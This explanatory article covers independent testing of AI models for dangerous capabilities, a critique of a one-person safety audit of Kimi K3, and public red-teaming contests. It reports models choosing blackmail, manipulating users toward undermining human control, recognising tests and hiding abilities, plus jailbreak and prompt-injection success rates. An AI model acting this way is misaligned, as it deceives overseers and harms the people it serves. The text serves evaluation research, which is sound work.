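# Independent testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the norms for publishing the results

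## What is independent testing for dangerous capabilities, and who does it?

Independent testers of dangerous capabilities work outside government and the companies that build AI models. They check models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. They give a model questions or tasks in one of these fields, record how well it does, and usually publish the result. Developers and government institutes run similar tests on a larger scale. What independent testers can do depends heavily on whether they can obtain the model itself.

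A language model consists mostly of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in training. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A clinic might download one, adapt it to taking medical notes, and run it on its own machines so that no patient record leaves the building. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and users send their requests to the company over the internet. "Open-weight" means less than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without the training data, nobody outside the developer can check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test.

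A dangerous capability is an ability that could help someone cause serious harm. Most such abilities also have ordinary uses. The standard example in AI is finding flaws in software, which is necessary both to repair them and to exploit them.

### Ability, willingness and uplift

Published tests often fail to distinguish between what a model knows or can do, whether it will do it when asked, and whether its help changes what a person achieves. For example, a model may know the tax code well but decline to fill in a tax return because its developer trained it to send people to an accountant. If it does help, its users may file returns no better than those of people who had only the official guidance booklet.

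Ability is hard to measure because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort and settings a tester uses to bring out what the model can do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. It still judged that its setup probably understated the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because its staff had not tuned the tests to them. A success therefore proves that a model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed under different settings.

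The usual measure of willingness is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. If a model declines 30 of 100 requests to identify a mushroom from a photograph, its refusal rate is 30 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure whether the model can tell a chanterelle from a poisonous lookalike. A refusal may also come from a provider filter, separate software that companies hosting models often use to block certain requests before they reach the model or certain answers before they reach the user.

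Two tests from 2026 illustrate how much a model's ability to do dangerous tasks can differ from its willingness to do them. The non-profit SaferAI set offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and to closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI had to leave that benchmark incomplete, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards but not its skill.

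In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the second test, on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, on 41 tasks that called for a working attack on a known software flaw, K3 never reached the most severe outcome, full control over what the target runs. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes could make this comparison only because they had access to the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, which members of the public cannot get.

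Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. To measure it, a researcher compares a group that attempts the task with the model to a group that attempts it without. Neither of these two tests involved such groups, so neither measured uplift. Suppose volunteers complete 60 of 100 tax returns correctly with a search engine and 80 with a new model. The uplift over a search engine is 20 returns per 100. If volunteers already complete 78 correctly with last year's model, which anyone can still download, the new model's uplift over the old one is two returns per 100.

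Marginal risk, which applies that last comparison to harm, is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools, texts and models already make possible. The idea is useful to developers of open-weight models, since a new release may add little to what the previous one made possible. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that small additions can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable by itself. For example, ten successive models that each improve on the last by two returns would together account for the full 20.

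### Who the testers are

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes risk assessment by the developer, by contractors, and by third parties who have no commercial tie to the developer. It says the advantages of third parties are their number (thousands of people are willing to take part), their more varied backgrounds, and their independence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), however, says that only a handful of well-resourced organisations have the expertise, computing power and reproducible methods for a rigorous outside evaluation. Both can be true, because far fewer people can build a test that produces a meaningful score than can put questions to a model.

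An independent tester can be one person who puts a list of questions to a model and writes up the results on a blog or forum. That person needs nobody's approval and can start on the day of release, but often has no colleague to check the scoring. Volunteer groups, which often form on the same forums, can divide the work, so that a biologist writes the questions and a programmer runs them. In a competition, an organiser sets the task, rules and deadline, and often offers a prize. Several AI developers offer bug bounties, which similarly reward anyone who reports a flaw. Bengio and colleagues list these bounties among ways of finding risks.

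Small non-profits and firms have staff and can build up a set of tests to reuse on new models. They include SaferAI and Far.ai. Far.ai does red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour or weaknesses in a system, and found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two firms that sell security software, Graphistry and Semgrep, each tested GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release and found it level with leading American models on security benchmarks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the security company Irregular ran the same model on hardware it controlled, with tests that ranged from short technical tasks to open-ended research on real targets. Testers that are independent of the developer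 can still have a stake in the results, since alarming findings can bring a security firm more business.

Journalists sometimes question a model themselves, but they matter more for reporting other people's results. TechCrunch reported the SaferAI figures above, and The Next Web then repeated them from TechCrunch. Details of method tend to be lost when results are passed on this way.

### Money, access and legal standing

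Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluation requires the freedom to judge and publish, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep testing over time. A lone tester of an open-weight model usually has the freedom, but the means and continuity cost money.

Computing is the smaller part of the cost of a modest test. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated company network cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. But one run is weak evidence of what a model can do. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on one such network in one attempt out of ten. If that is its true rate, a tester who can afford only three attempts has a 73 per cent chance of seeing no complete success, and may well report that the model cannot do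 it. Building the test costs even more, because specialists have to design the network and check that the attack is possible. Outsiders avoid part of this cost by using public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University test behind the figure of 41 tasks.

Developers' own teams have access to the model, its internal records and the engineers who built it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that because companies hold this material, they largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays, what reaches the public and how people interpret it. Outside evaluators invited by a company get some of this access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes it as typically limited in depth, technical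 information and time. Access to the next model also depends on good relations with the developer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this may pressure assessors to avoid unwelcome findings. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication followed quickly.

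Government institutes are in a stronger position, as the switched-off safeguards in the Kimi K3 comparison suggest, but official status does not guarantee the means to test models. In a 2025 joint exercise of national institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access it relied on achieved partial independence at most.

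A tester's legal position depends on whether they have a contract with the developer. An embedded evaluator can negotiate a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes writing one into the evaluation agreement. An individual who tests a closed model through an ordinary account has no such agreement, and the company can suspend the account. Someone who tests a downloaded model has no account to lose, though the model's licence and ordinary criminal law still apply. Several American states have begun to give outside evaluators a formal status. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for designation as independent verifiers but does not require developers to use one, while Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. Both laws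 are aimed at professional bodies and do little for individual volunteers.

### What open weights make possible, and what they make permanent

With a closed model, a tester works through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. If the weights are open, a tester who has the file can ask questions without any company's approval, and no provider filters the questions or answers unless the tester chooses to use a hosted copy.

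With open weights, the version also stays fixed. AISI lists this among their benefits, since providers cannot change or withdraw a model already in use. A company can change a closed model while outsiders are testing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. That was right for users, but sceptics could no longer rerun the evaluators' tests on the withdrawn version through the public service.

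If a model's weights are open, anyone with the hardware can check a published score by downloading the same file and running the same tasks, as long as the first tester published the tasks and settings. Any difference between the two results then comes from chance or elicitation, not from a hidden update to the model. The hardware requirement is a serious limit, though. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up 750 gigabytes at one byte each, more than an ordinary desktop computer can hold in memory. Many individuals therefore rent machines, test smaller models, or run compressed copies that may perform a little worse than the original.

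Outsiders can also test versions of a model that have been modified as a malicious user might modify them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tests necessary for judging real risk, because enough retraining can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Thousands of variants with the safeguards disabled are already in circulation.

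The properties that help testers also make release irreversible, because a company can neither alter nor recall the copies people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone adopt it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

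A tester who finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can tell the developer, who can block it. When the weights are already public, nobody can withdraw the ability, and a published finding reaches both those who might defend against it and those who might use it. The risk that arises from spreading true information is called an information hazard. A milder example is an accurate map of where a rare orchid grows, which helps conservationists but also leads collectors to the plant.

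Timing therefore matters, and some developers delay release to allow for testing. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, after finding the model highly capable at exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This is not yet common practice. Z.ai published no safety framework for the previous model, GLM-5.2. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its standards for evaluation. The American government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

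Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on a general index. Official testers do examine open-weight models, but often after release. For example, CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released it.

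## What can one person's audit of an open-weight model show?

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Two weeks later, Ajay Agarwal published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) as sole author, under the name Anzen Research. UK AISI and CAISI had already tested the model's cyber skills, so Agarwal looked mainly at its behaviour, including whether it would blackmail, lie, manipulate or refuse, and whether it noticed that it was being tested. The audit also includes two tests of knowledge, which bear most directly on dangerous capabilities.

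One person could do this much testing because other people had already written the tests. Agarwal ran them in Inspect, a free testing framework from AISI. The Inspect Evals documentation page *WMDP* gives a one-line command that runs the whole set of biology questions on a model.

The knowledge tests were 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark) and 2,000 questions on computer security from CyberMetric. For behaviour, Agarwal used:

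- 1,000 items from MASK, which tests honesty under pressure
- 600 from APE, which tests whether a model will try to talk people into harmful things
- 500 from XSTest, half of them unsafe requests and half harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program
- 313 from StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- three role-play scenarios, with 100 runs each per configuration, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak secrets or cause a death

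Every test used a single message, no tools and the provider's default settings. The results therefore describe ordinary use and may understate what K3 can do with more careful elicitation.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so Agarwal used hosted copies in two configurations. The Moonshot configuration sent requests to the developer's own service, where K3 reasons in writing before it answers and a provider filter was active. The Together configuration sent them to a copy of the official weights at the hosting company Together AI, with reasoning switched off and no provider filter.

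Agarwal also ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in the same period, which is better practice than copying old scores from earlier papers. GPT-4's published biology score of 81.6 per cent, for example, comes from an earlier version of the test with 1,520 questions. Agarwal cites that score in the text but leaves it out of the charts.

### What the knowledge score measures

K3 answered 88.9 per cent of the biology questions correctly, with a 95 per cent interval of 87.1 to 90.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 86.7 per cent and GPT-4o 85.0 per cent (83.0 to 86.9). K3's lead over GPT-4o, about 50 questions, is probably real, since their intervals don't quite overlap. Its smaller lead over DeepSeek V4-Pro could be due to chance. On the security questions, K3 scored 95.5 per cent, the highest of the four models.

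On this evidence, K3 adds little to what GPT-4o could already provide in 2024. But GPT-4o scored 85 per cent on this test, which leaves little room for a higher score, so K3 could be much better at harder biology without the test showing it.

The questions come from *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). They wanted a public test that would not spread dangerous information, so they asked about closely related knowledge and removed anything their experts flagged as sensitive. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for the sensitive ones, they tested two models on 122 sensitive biology questions they had withheld. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions.

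According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also involves no laboratory work and no human user, so it cannot measure uplift.

A multiple-choice test may not measure knowledge cleanly, because the right answer is always among the options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, describes an experiment in which three models were given only the four options, without the question. All three picked the right option for 405 of the test's 1,273 questions. If they had been guessing independently, this would have happened about 20 times. When the researchers removed those questions, the score of one of their own models fell from 52.8 to 43.2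 per cent.

A model that answers a multiple-choice question after seeing only the answer choices isn't always cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed beside Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question must be about recycling, in which case it has more or less answered the question.

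Such shortcuts can't account for most of K3's score. K3 answered about 1,132 questions correctly. Even if it got all 405 easy ones right, it must also have got at least 727 of the other 868 (84 per cent) right. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the questions have been public since March 2024 and may have been in K3's training data.

### How a block can pass for ignorance

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4 per cent on the same biology questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would give 25 per cent, and a reader who saw only the score would conclude that the model knew almost no biology. In fact a filter had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. Sonnet answered the other 516 and got about 336 of them right:

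| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| 336 correct out of all 1,273 questions | 26.4% |
| 336 correct out of the 516 answered | 65.1% |

The low score counts every blocked question as a wrong answer. The confidence interval around 26.4 per cent would be narrow, from about 24 to 29, because it reflects only chance variation and not the effect of the filter.

Researchers also look for a score this low when they try to delete knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues did this to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and took the fall in its biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent as evidence of success. Sonnet's knowledge was intact, but it scored even lower than the altered Zephyr-7B.

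The 65.1 per cent is closer to the truth but doesn't measure Sonnet's ability either. Its true score could be anywhere from 26.4 per cent, if it would have got all the blocked questions wrong, to 85.9 per cent, slightly above GPT-4o's, if it would have got them all right. The questions that got through are not a random sample, because a filter blocks the ones that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. It is also odd that a 2026 model did no better on the questions it answered than Zephyr-7B did on the original test. Perhaps some of the 516 "answers" were refusals by the model itself, which would also count as errors.

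Agarwal identifies the 26.4 per cent as an artefact of the filter and reports both figures. The same problem seems to remain in the audit's Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that puts test-takers and questions on a single scale. It assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by one unit answers correctly 73 per cent of the time. Sonnet had the lowest estimated ability of the three comparison models. But the fit uses all 1,273 biology questions and apparently treats the 757 blocks as wrong answers, which would lower Sonnet's estimated ability and make every blocked question look harder than it is.

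A filter also affected K3's results. In the Moonshot configuration, 93.1 per cent of what Agarwal calls benign WMDP items returned empty responses. If that share held for the whole test, K3 could have scored at most 7 per cent in that configuration, even if every remaining answer was correct. The 88.9 per cent score must therefore come from the Together configuration, although Agarwal does not say so.

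Developers face the same difficulty when they compare their models with rivals' models. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, includes an in-house coding benchmark of 80 tasks, some of them about security. K3 scored 72.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8, but ten of Sol's tasks ended in refusals. If Moonshot counted those as failures, they could have lowered Sol's score by up to 12.5 points, more than the 8.1-point gap between the models. To its credit, Moonshot published the number of refusals, so readers can calculate this possible effect.

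A filter that empties a model's answers can make it look ignorant on a knowledge test but well behaved on a safety test, because an empty answer contains no blackmail, lies or attempts at manipulation. Agarwal reports empty answers for the biology questions and for most of the harmless XSTest requests, but gives no count of them for the blackmail, honesty and persuasion tests, where it would matter just as much.

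### How far the results moved between configurations

K3 behaved so differently in the two configurations that a reader who saw only one set of results would form a very different view of the model.

| Test | Moonshot, reasoning on, filter | Together, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (MASK) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control (APE) | 7% | 95% |
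| Attempts to persuade users of plainly harmful things (APE) | 0% | 58% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused (XSTest) | 98% | 86.5% |

Chance cannot explain the larger differences. With 100 runs, a blackmail rate of 4 per cent has a confidence interval of 1.1 to 9.9 per cent, well below 22 per cent. The range of 22 to 26 per cent comes from two automatic methods that classified the same transcripts differently. K3 never leaked secrets or caused a death in the other two scenarios, so the choice of scenario matters as much as the configuration.

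The comparison models varied even more. DeepSeek V4-Pro chose blackmail in 98 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 13 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Yet DeepSeek V4-Pro did best of the four on StrongREJECT and Sonnet did worst, so a model's rank on one safety test is a poor guide to its rank on another. K3 scored 0.048 on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, about the same as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret because Agarwal doesn't state which configuration produced it, and the other results changed so much between configurations.

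The audit cannot show whether the filter or the reasoning caused the difference, because Agarwal changed the host and the reasoning setting at the same time. The two changes came together partly because Moonshot doesn't offer K3 without reasoning. Its documentation page, *Reasoning Effort*, lists low, high and maximum effort but no way to turn reasoning off. Together AI leaves reasoning on by default but lets users turn it off, according to its *Kimi K3 Quickstart*.

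Running K3 at Together with reasoning on could have separated the two causes. If K3 had still chosen blackmail in about a quarter of those runs, the host would be the likely cause. If the rate had dropped to about 4 per cent, the likely cause would be reasoning. A host effect might still have come from the filter, the serving software or the default settings.

In discussing the results, Agarwal nevertheless attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning setting. The design doesn't support this. The claim that the filter caused the refusals of harmless requests is better supported, since Agarwal could see that most of those requests got empty responses.

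Agarwal also calls the Moonshot results a lower bound on K3's misbehaviour. That is reasonable given the filter, which can only remove answers. It is less clearly right given the effect of reasoning, which might lead a model to decide against blackmail or help it plan the blackmail. The Together configuration runs K3 in a mode that the developer doesn't offer. Anyone can rent that mode, so the results matter, but they may not describe how K3 behaves for most of its users.

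*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong forum post by another group of outsiders, reports on 22 models tested in the same blackmail scenario, with 100 runs per condition. The group had earlier changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, for a small model called Ministral 8B. More permissive instructions raised its blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent. This swing is larger than K3's and, unlike K3's, has a known cause.

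### Models that recognise the test

Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts by hand, without seeing how the automatic judges had classified them, and found an explicit statement in K3's output in every one that the situation was a test. K3 used the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the published test, in 42 transcripts and named Anthropic, the company that created it, in 53. The most likely explanation is that K3's training data included discussions of the test. This is a standing problem for testers who rely on public material, because developers can easily collect it along with the rest of the internet.

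Agarwal used two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to count such statements in the other runs, and checked them against the 100 hand-read transcripts. GPT-5.4 agreed with Agarwal on 93 of the 100, and Sonnet agreed on 73. In every disagreement, the judge missed a statement that Agarwal had found, which Agarwal attributes to the judges having received only the first 6,000 characters of each transcript.

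Raw agreement can flatter a judge, since two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been left over:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Expected agreement depends on each side's share of yes answers. All of Agarwal's answers were yes and 93 per cent of GPT-5.4's were, so they would agree on 93 per cent of cases by chance. The observed agreement is also 93 per cent, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.93) / 0.07 = 0. For Sonnet, it is (0.73 − 0.73) / 0.27 = 0. A judge that found only five of the 100 statements would also get 0. When one side puts every case in the same category, kappa can't be used to distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

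Agarwal therefore reports a different statistic, prevalence-adjusted agreement, which assumes that chance agreement is always one half. Under that assumption, the statistic equals twice the observed agreement minus one. This gives 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86 for GPT-5.4 and 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46 for Sonnet.

This is a sensible way round the arithmetic, but it doesn't fill the underlying gap. K3 recognised the test in all 100 transcripts, so they can be used to measure how often a judge misses a real statement, but not how often it reports one that isn't there. A judge that answered yes every time would score a perfect 1. The judges found almost no such statements from GPT-4o (0 per cent) or DeepSeek V4-Pro (1 per cent), which offers some indirect reassurance. Agarwal could have settled the question by reading some of those transcripts by hand too.

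Agarwal also reports a "consensus" of 69 per cent between the two judges. If this means that both said yes in 69 of the 100 cases, then both said no in only three and they disagreed in 28. Kappa is meaningful here because neither judge gave the same answer every time, and on that reading it is about 0.07. The judges agreed hardly more than chance would predict, so the recognition rates for transcripts that no human read should have wide margins of error.

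Anthropic has treated a model's recognition that it is being tested as a reason to distrust results on these scenarios. The company said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025, on a blog about AI and programming). The usual concern is that a model behaves well because it knows it is being watched, but recognition may also lead to worse behaviour. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes models that do the harmful thing after reasoning that the situation is fictional and nobody will get hurt.

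K3's results fit neither pattern neatly. In the Together configuration, the judges found recognition in 98 per cent of the runs where K3 could cause a death, and K3 never caused one. In the blackmail scenario they found recognition in 91 per cent of runs, and K3 chose blackmail in about a quarter. In the leaking scenario they found recognition in only 36 per cent, and K3 leaked nothing. The blackmail rate could be too low because K3 behaved better than it otherwise would, or too high because it was playing along with a story, and the audit cannot show which.

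Models can commonly recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 746 test and real-world transcripts and asked which were which. Each model's score is how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. K3 recognised testing without being asked, but the question prompted these models to consider the possibility, so Li and colleagues regard the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

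This problem affects the knowledge scores less. A model that recognises an exam might deliberately do badly, but it can't deliberately do well unless it knows the answers or has at least memorised them. Recognition is therefore more of a reason to doubt a low score than a high one like K3's 88.9 per cent.

### Checking the audit against its own claims

Agarwal states at the top of the audit that all logs are public, but reports in the methods section that the public files contain question-by-question records of the biology and security tests only for the three comparison models, not for K3. Readers therefore can't check the audit's most prominent capability result, the 88.9 per cent, against the records. They can't see which questions K3 got wrong, whether any answers were empty, or how it did on the 868 questions that resist shortcuts. Anyone who can pay for the computing can still rerun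 the test, but if the result differed, the rerun would not explain why.

The paper also has smaller errors. The interval for Sonnet's 65.1 per cent, 62.4 to 67.7, fits 1,273 answers, but Sonnet gave only 516, so the interval should be about 61 to 69. The methods section gives 1,273 biology questions for K3, but the appendix gives 6,365, exactly five times as many. Agarwal may have run the test five times, in which case the repeats would help measure K3's consistency but wouldn't amount to five times as many questions. The appendix also describes the blackmail range of 22 to 26 per cent as the spread between configurations, but the results section attributes it to two ways of classifying one configuration. The heading "Limitations" has no text under it.

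None of these errors changes the main findings, and readers can find the errors only because Agarwal published so much. Many larger organisations publish less about how they got their numbers. Anyone who wants to redo the analysis can use the comparison models' logs. Agarwal gives ranges where a single score would have drawn more attention, says which figures measure a filter, and discloses awkward facts, such as that OpenAI revoked the key used for some of the tests.

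Agarwal also offered Moonshot a right of reply and promised to add any response word for word. Agarwal sent the request on 6 August, and Moonshot had not answered by the date on the audit, four days later. That gave the company little time to check a dozen results, some of which depend on how its own filter works. Probably only Moonshot could have said what the filter blocked and why. A colleague could have caught most of the other problems before publication by comparing different parts of the audit.

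## What do competitions and small organisations add?

A competition brings in a panel of judges and many more testers than a one-person audit like Agarwal's. A small organisation can bring specialists in a particular kind of harm. But someone has to pay for the work, choose the questions and grade the answers, and these decisions affect what the tests find.

### How OpenAI's contest worked

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and opened a public contest to find flaws in the smaller one. The contest ran for three weeks on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with a $500,000 prize fund. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), gpt-oss-20b runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, so entrants didn't need the rented hardware that a model like Kimi K3 requires.

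Under the competition rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), a team could submit up to five flaws, each with the inputs, the model's outputs and the means to reproduce them. It also had to write up how it found the flaws and who might exploit them. Submissions stayed private until the deadline.

Entrants could inspect the weights but not retrain or alter them. Everyone therefore tested the same model, but no one could test the modified versions that Casper and colleagues consider necessary for judging real risk. OpenAI had tested such versions before release.

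Judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and what it added to testing methods. A duplicate of a known flaw got 0 for novelty. A team needed a fully scripted run with clear instructions to get even 5 for reproducibility. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI, and the others included staff of Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research.

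The topics on OpenAI's list were mostly bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deception, sabotage, hidden goals, leaking data, destructive use of tools, and hiding its abilities during a test. Biology, chemistry and cyberattack were not on the list. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered the first two separately, inviting experienced researchers to apply to test the safeguards of a closed model. The open contest still matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model that hides its abilities can score low on any test of them and so seem safer than it is.

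MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a Munich research centre with a team in the contest, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. Unless teams averaged about five or more members, most participants never submitted anything. OpenAI still got more than 600 reports for about $830 each, because it paid only ten winners, who received $50,000 apiece. More than 98 per cent of the teams got no money. Some entrants gained publicity. Holistic AI, which sells AI oversight software, announced its win in a press release that also named its corporate clients.

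Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop. The entrant ndurner, who received an honourable mention, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that one team had published its code and found that the flaw it identified in gpt-oss also affected o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Outsiders had thus found a fault in a closed model by studying an open one. Because the write-ups are public, other researchers can also rerun the experiments and dispute the judges' decisions, which they can rarely do with a developer's internal tests.

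### What the sponsor decides

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, published two days after the contest opened, Weedon (2025) praised OpenAI for involving the public but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. Weedon, who used to lead red teaming at the games company Niantic, objected that the contest sought new flaws and gave little emphasis to known harms, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. OpenAI had not made clear which flaws it already knew of or whether it had fixed them. Weedon also wanted the company to publish what it did with the findings, since otherwise a contest may only make a developer look accountable.

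The contest had a good reason to reward novelty, since the judges might otherwise have received hundreds of copies of the same well-known trick. But the rule also means that the contest's public record over-represents unusual flaws. A team that showed gpt-oss-20b still had an old, serious flaw would have scored nothing for novelty, however many users the flaw put at risk.

A sponsor can unintentionally shape the findings through the instructions it gives testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much these instructions matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to target each of three kinds of harm at each of three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. They gave these to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. About 17 per cent succeeded.

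The kind of harm the attacker was told to look for affected its success almost as much as the model it attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change in the target model by 1.31. If the success rate were 17 per cent, the first change would raise it to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent.

Smaller choices also had effects. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not, although other differences between the five original texts may explain part of that gap. An AI model carried out the attacks and a single AI model graded every result, so the figures may not carry over to human contestants. Instructions could plausibly affect people in the same direction, though, especially when money depends on following them.

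Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that participants were not asked to look for. They recommend that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe them. OpenAI did well here by publishing its contest's topics and scoring rules, which allowed Weedon to criticise the contest's scope within two days.

### Why a contest can't show how common a flaw is

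Suppose a publisher offers prizes for finding misprints in an encyclopaedia and receives 600 entries. The publisher can now correct those misprints, but it still doesn't know how many there are per page, because readers sent in only the pages with mistakes and probably looked first where they expected to find them.

The gpt-oss-20b contest has the same limitation. One reproducible submission proves that a flaw exists, however many other people's attempts fail. But the judges gave no marks for counting failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. If no team had reported a particular flaw, that would also have been weak evidence that the model didn't have it, since perhaps nobody had looked.

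Some contests record every attempt. In a contest held with AISI, Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, logged 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. A later contest on the same company's platform tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could take control of AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that its 464 participants held 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions and achieved 8,648 successful attacks. That is a success rate of 3.2 per cent per chat, or 12.8 per cent per submission.

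The organisers of that later contest also hid the models' names and effectively randomised which model each participant saw first. Otherwise participants might have concentrated on a famous model, which would have looked worse simply because more people attacked it.

Even with a full record, the rate describes people who were trying to win a prize. Ordinary users would run into most of these flaws less often, but a persistent attacker has a much better chance than the rate for a single attempt suggests. If attempts were independent and each had a 3.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures.

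### A comparison commissioned by a cloud company

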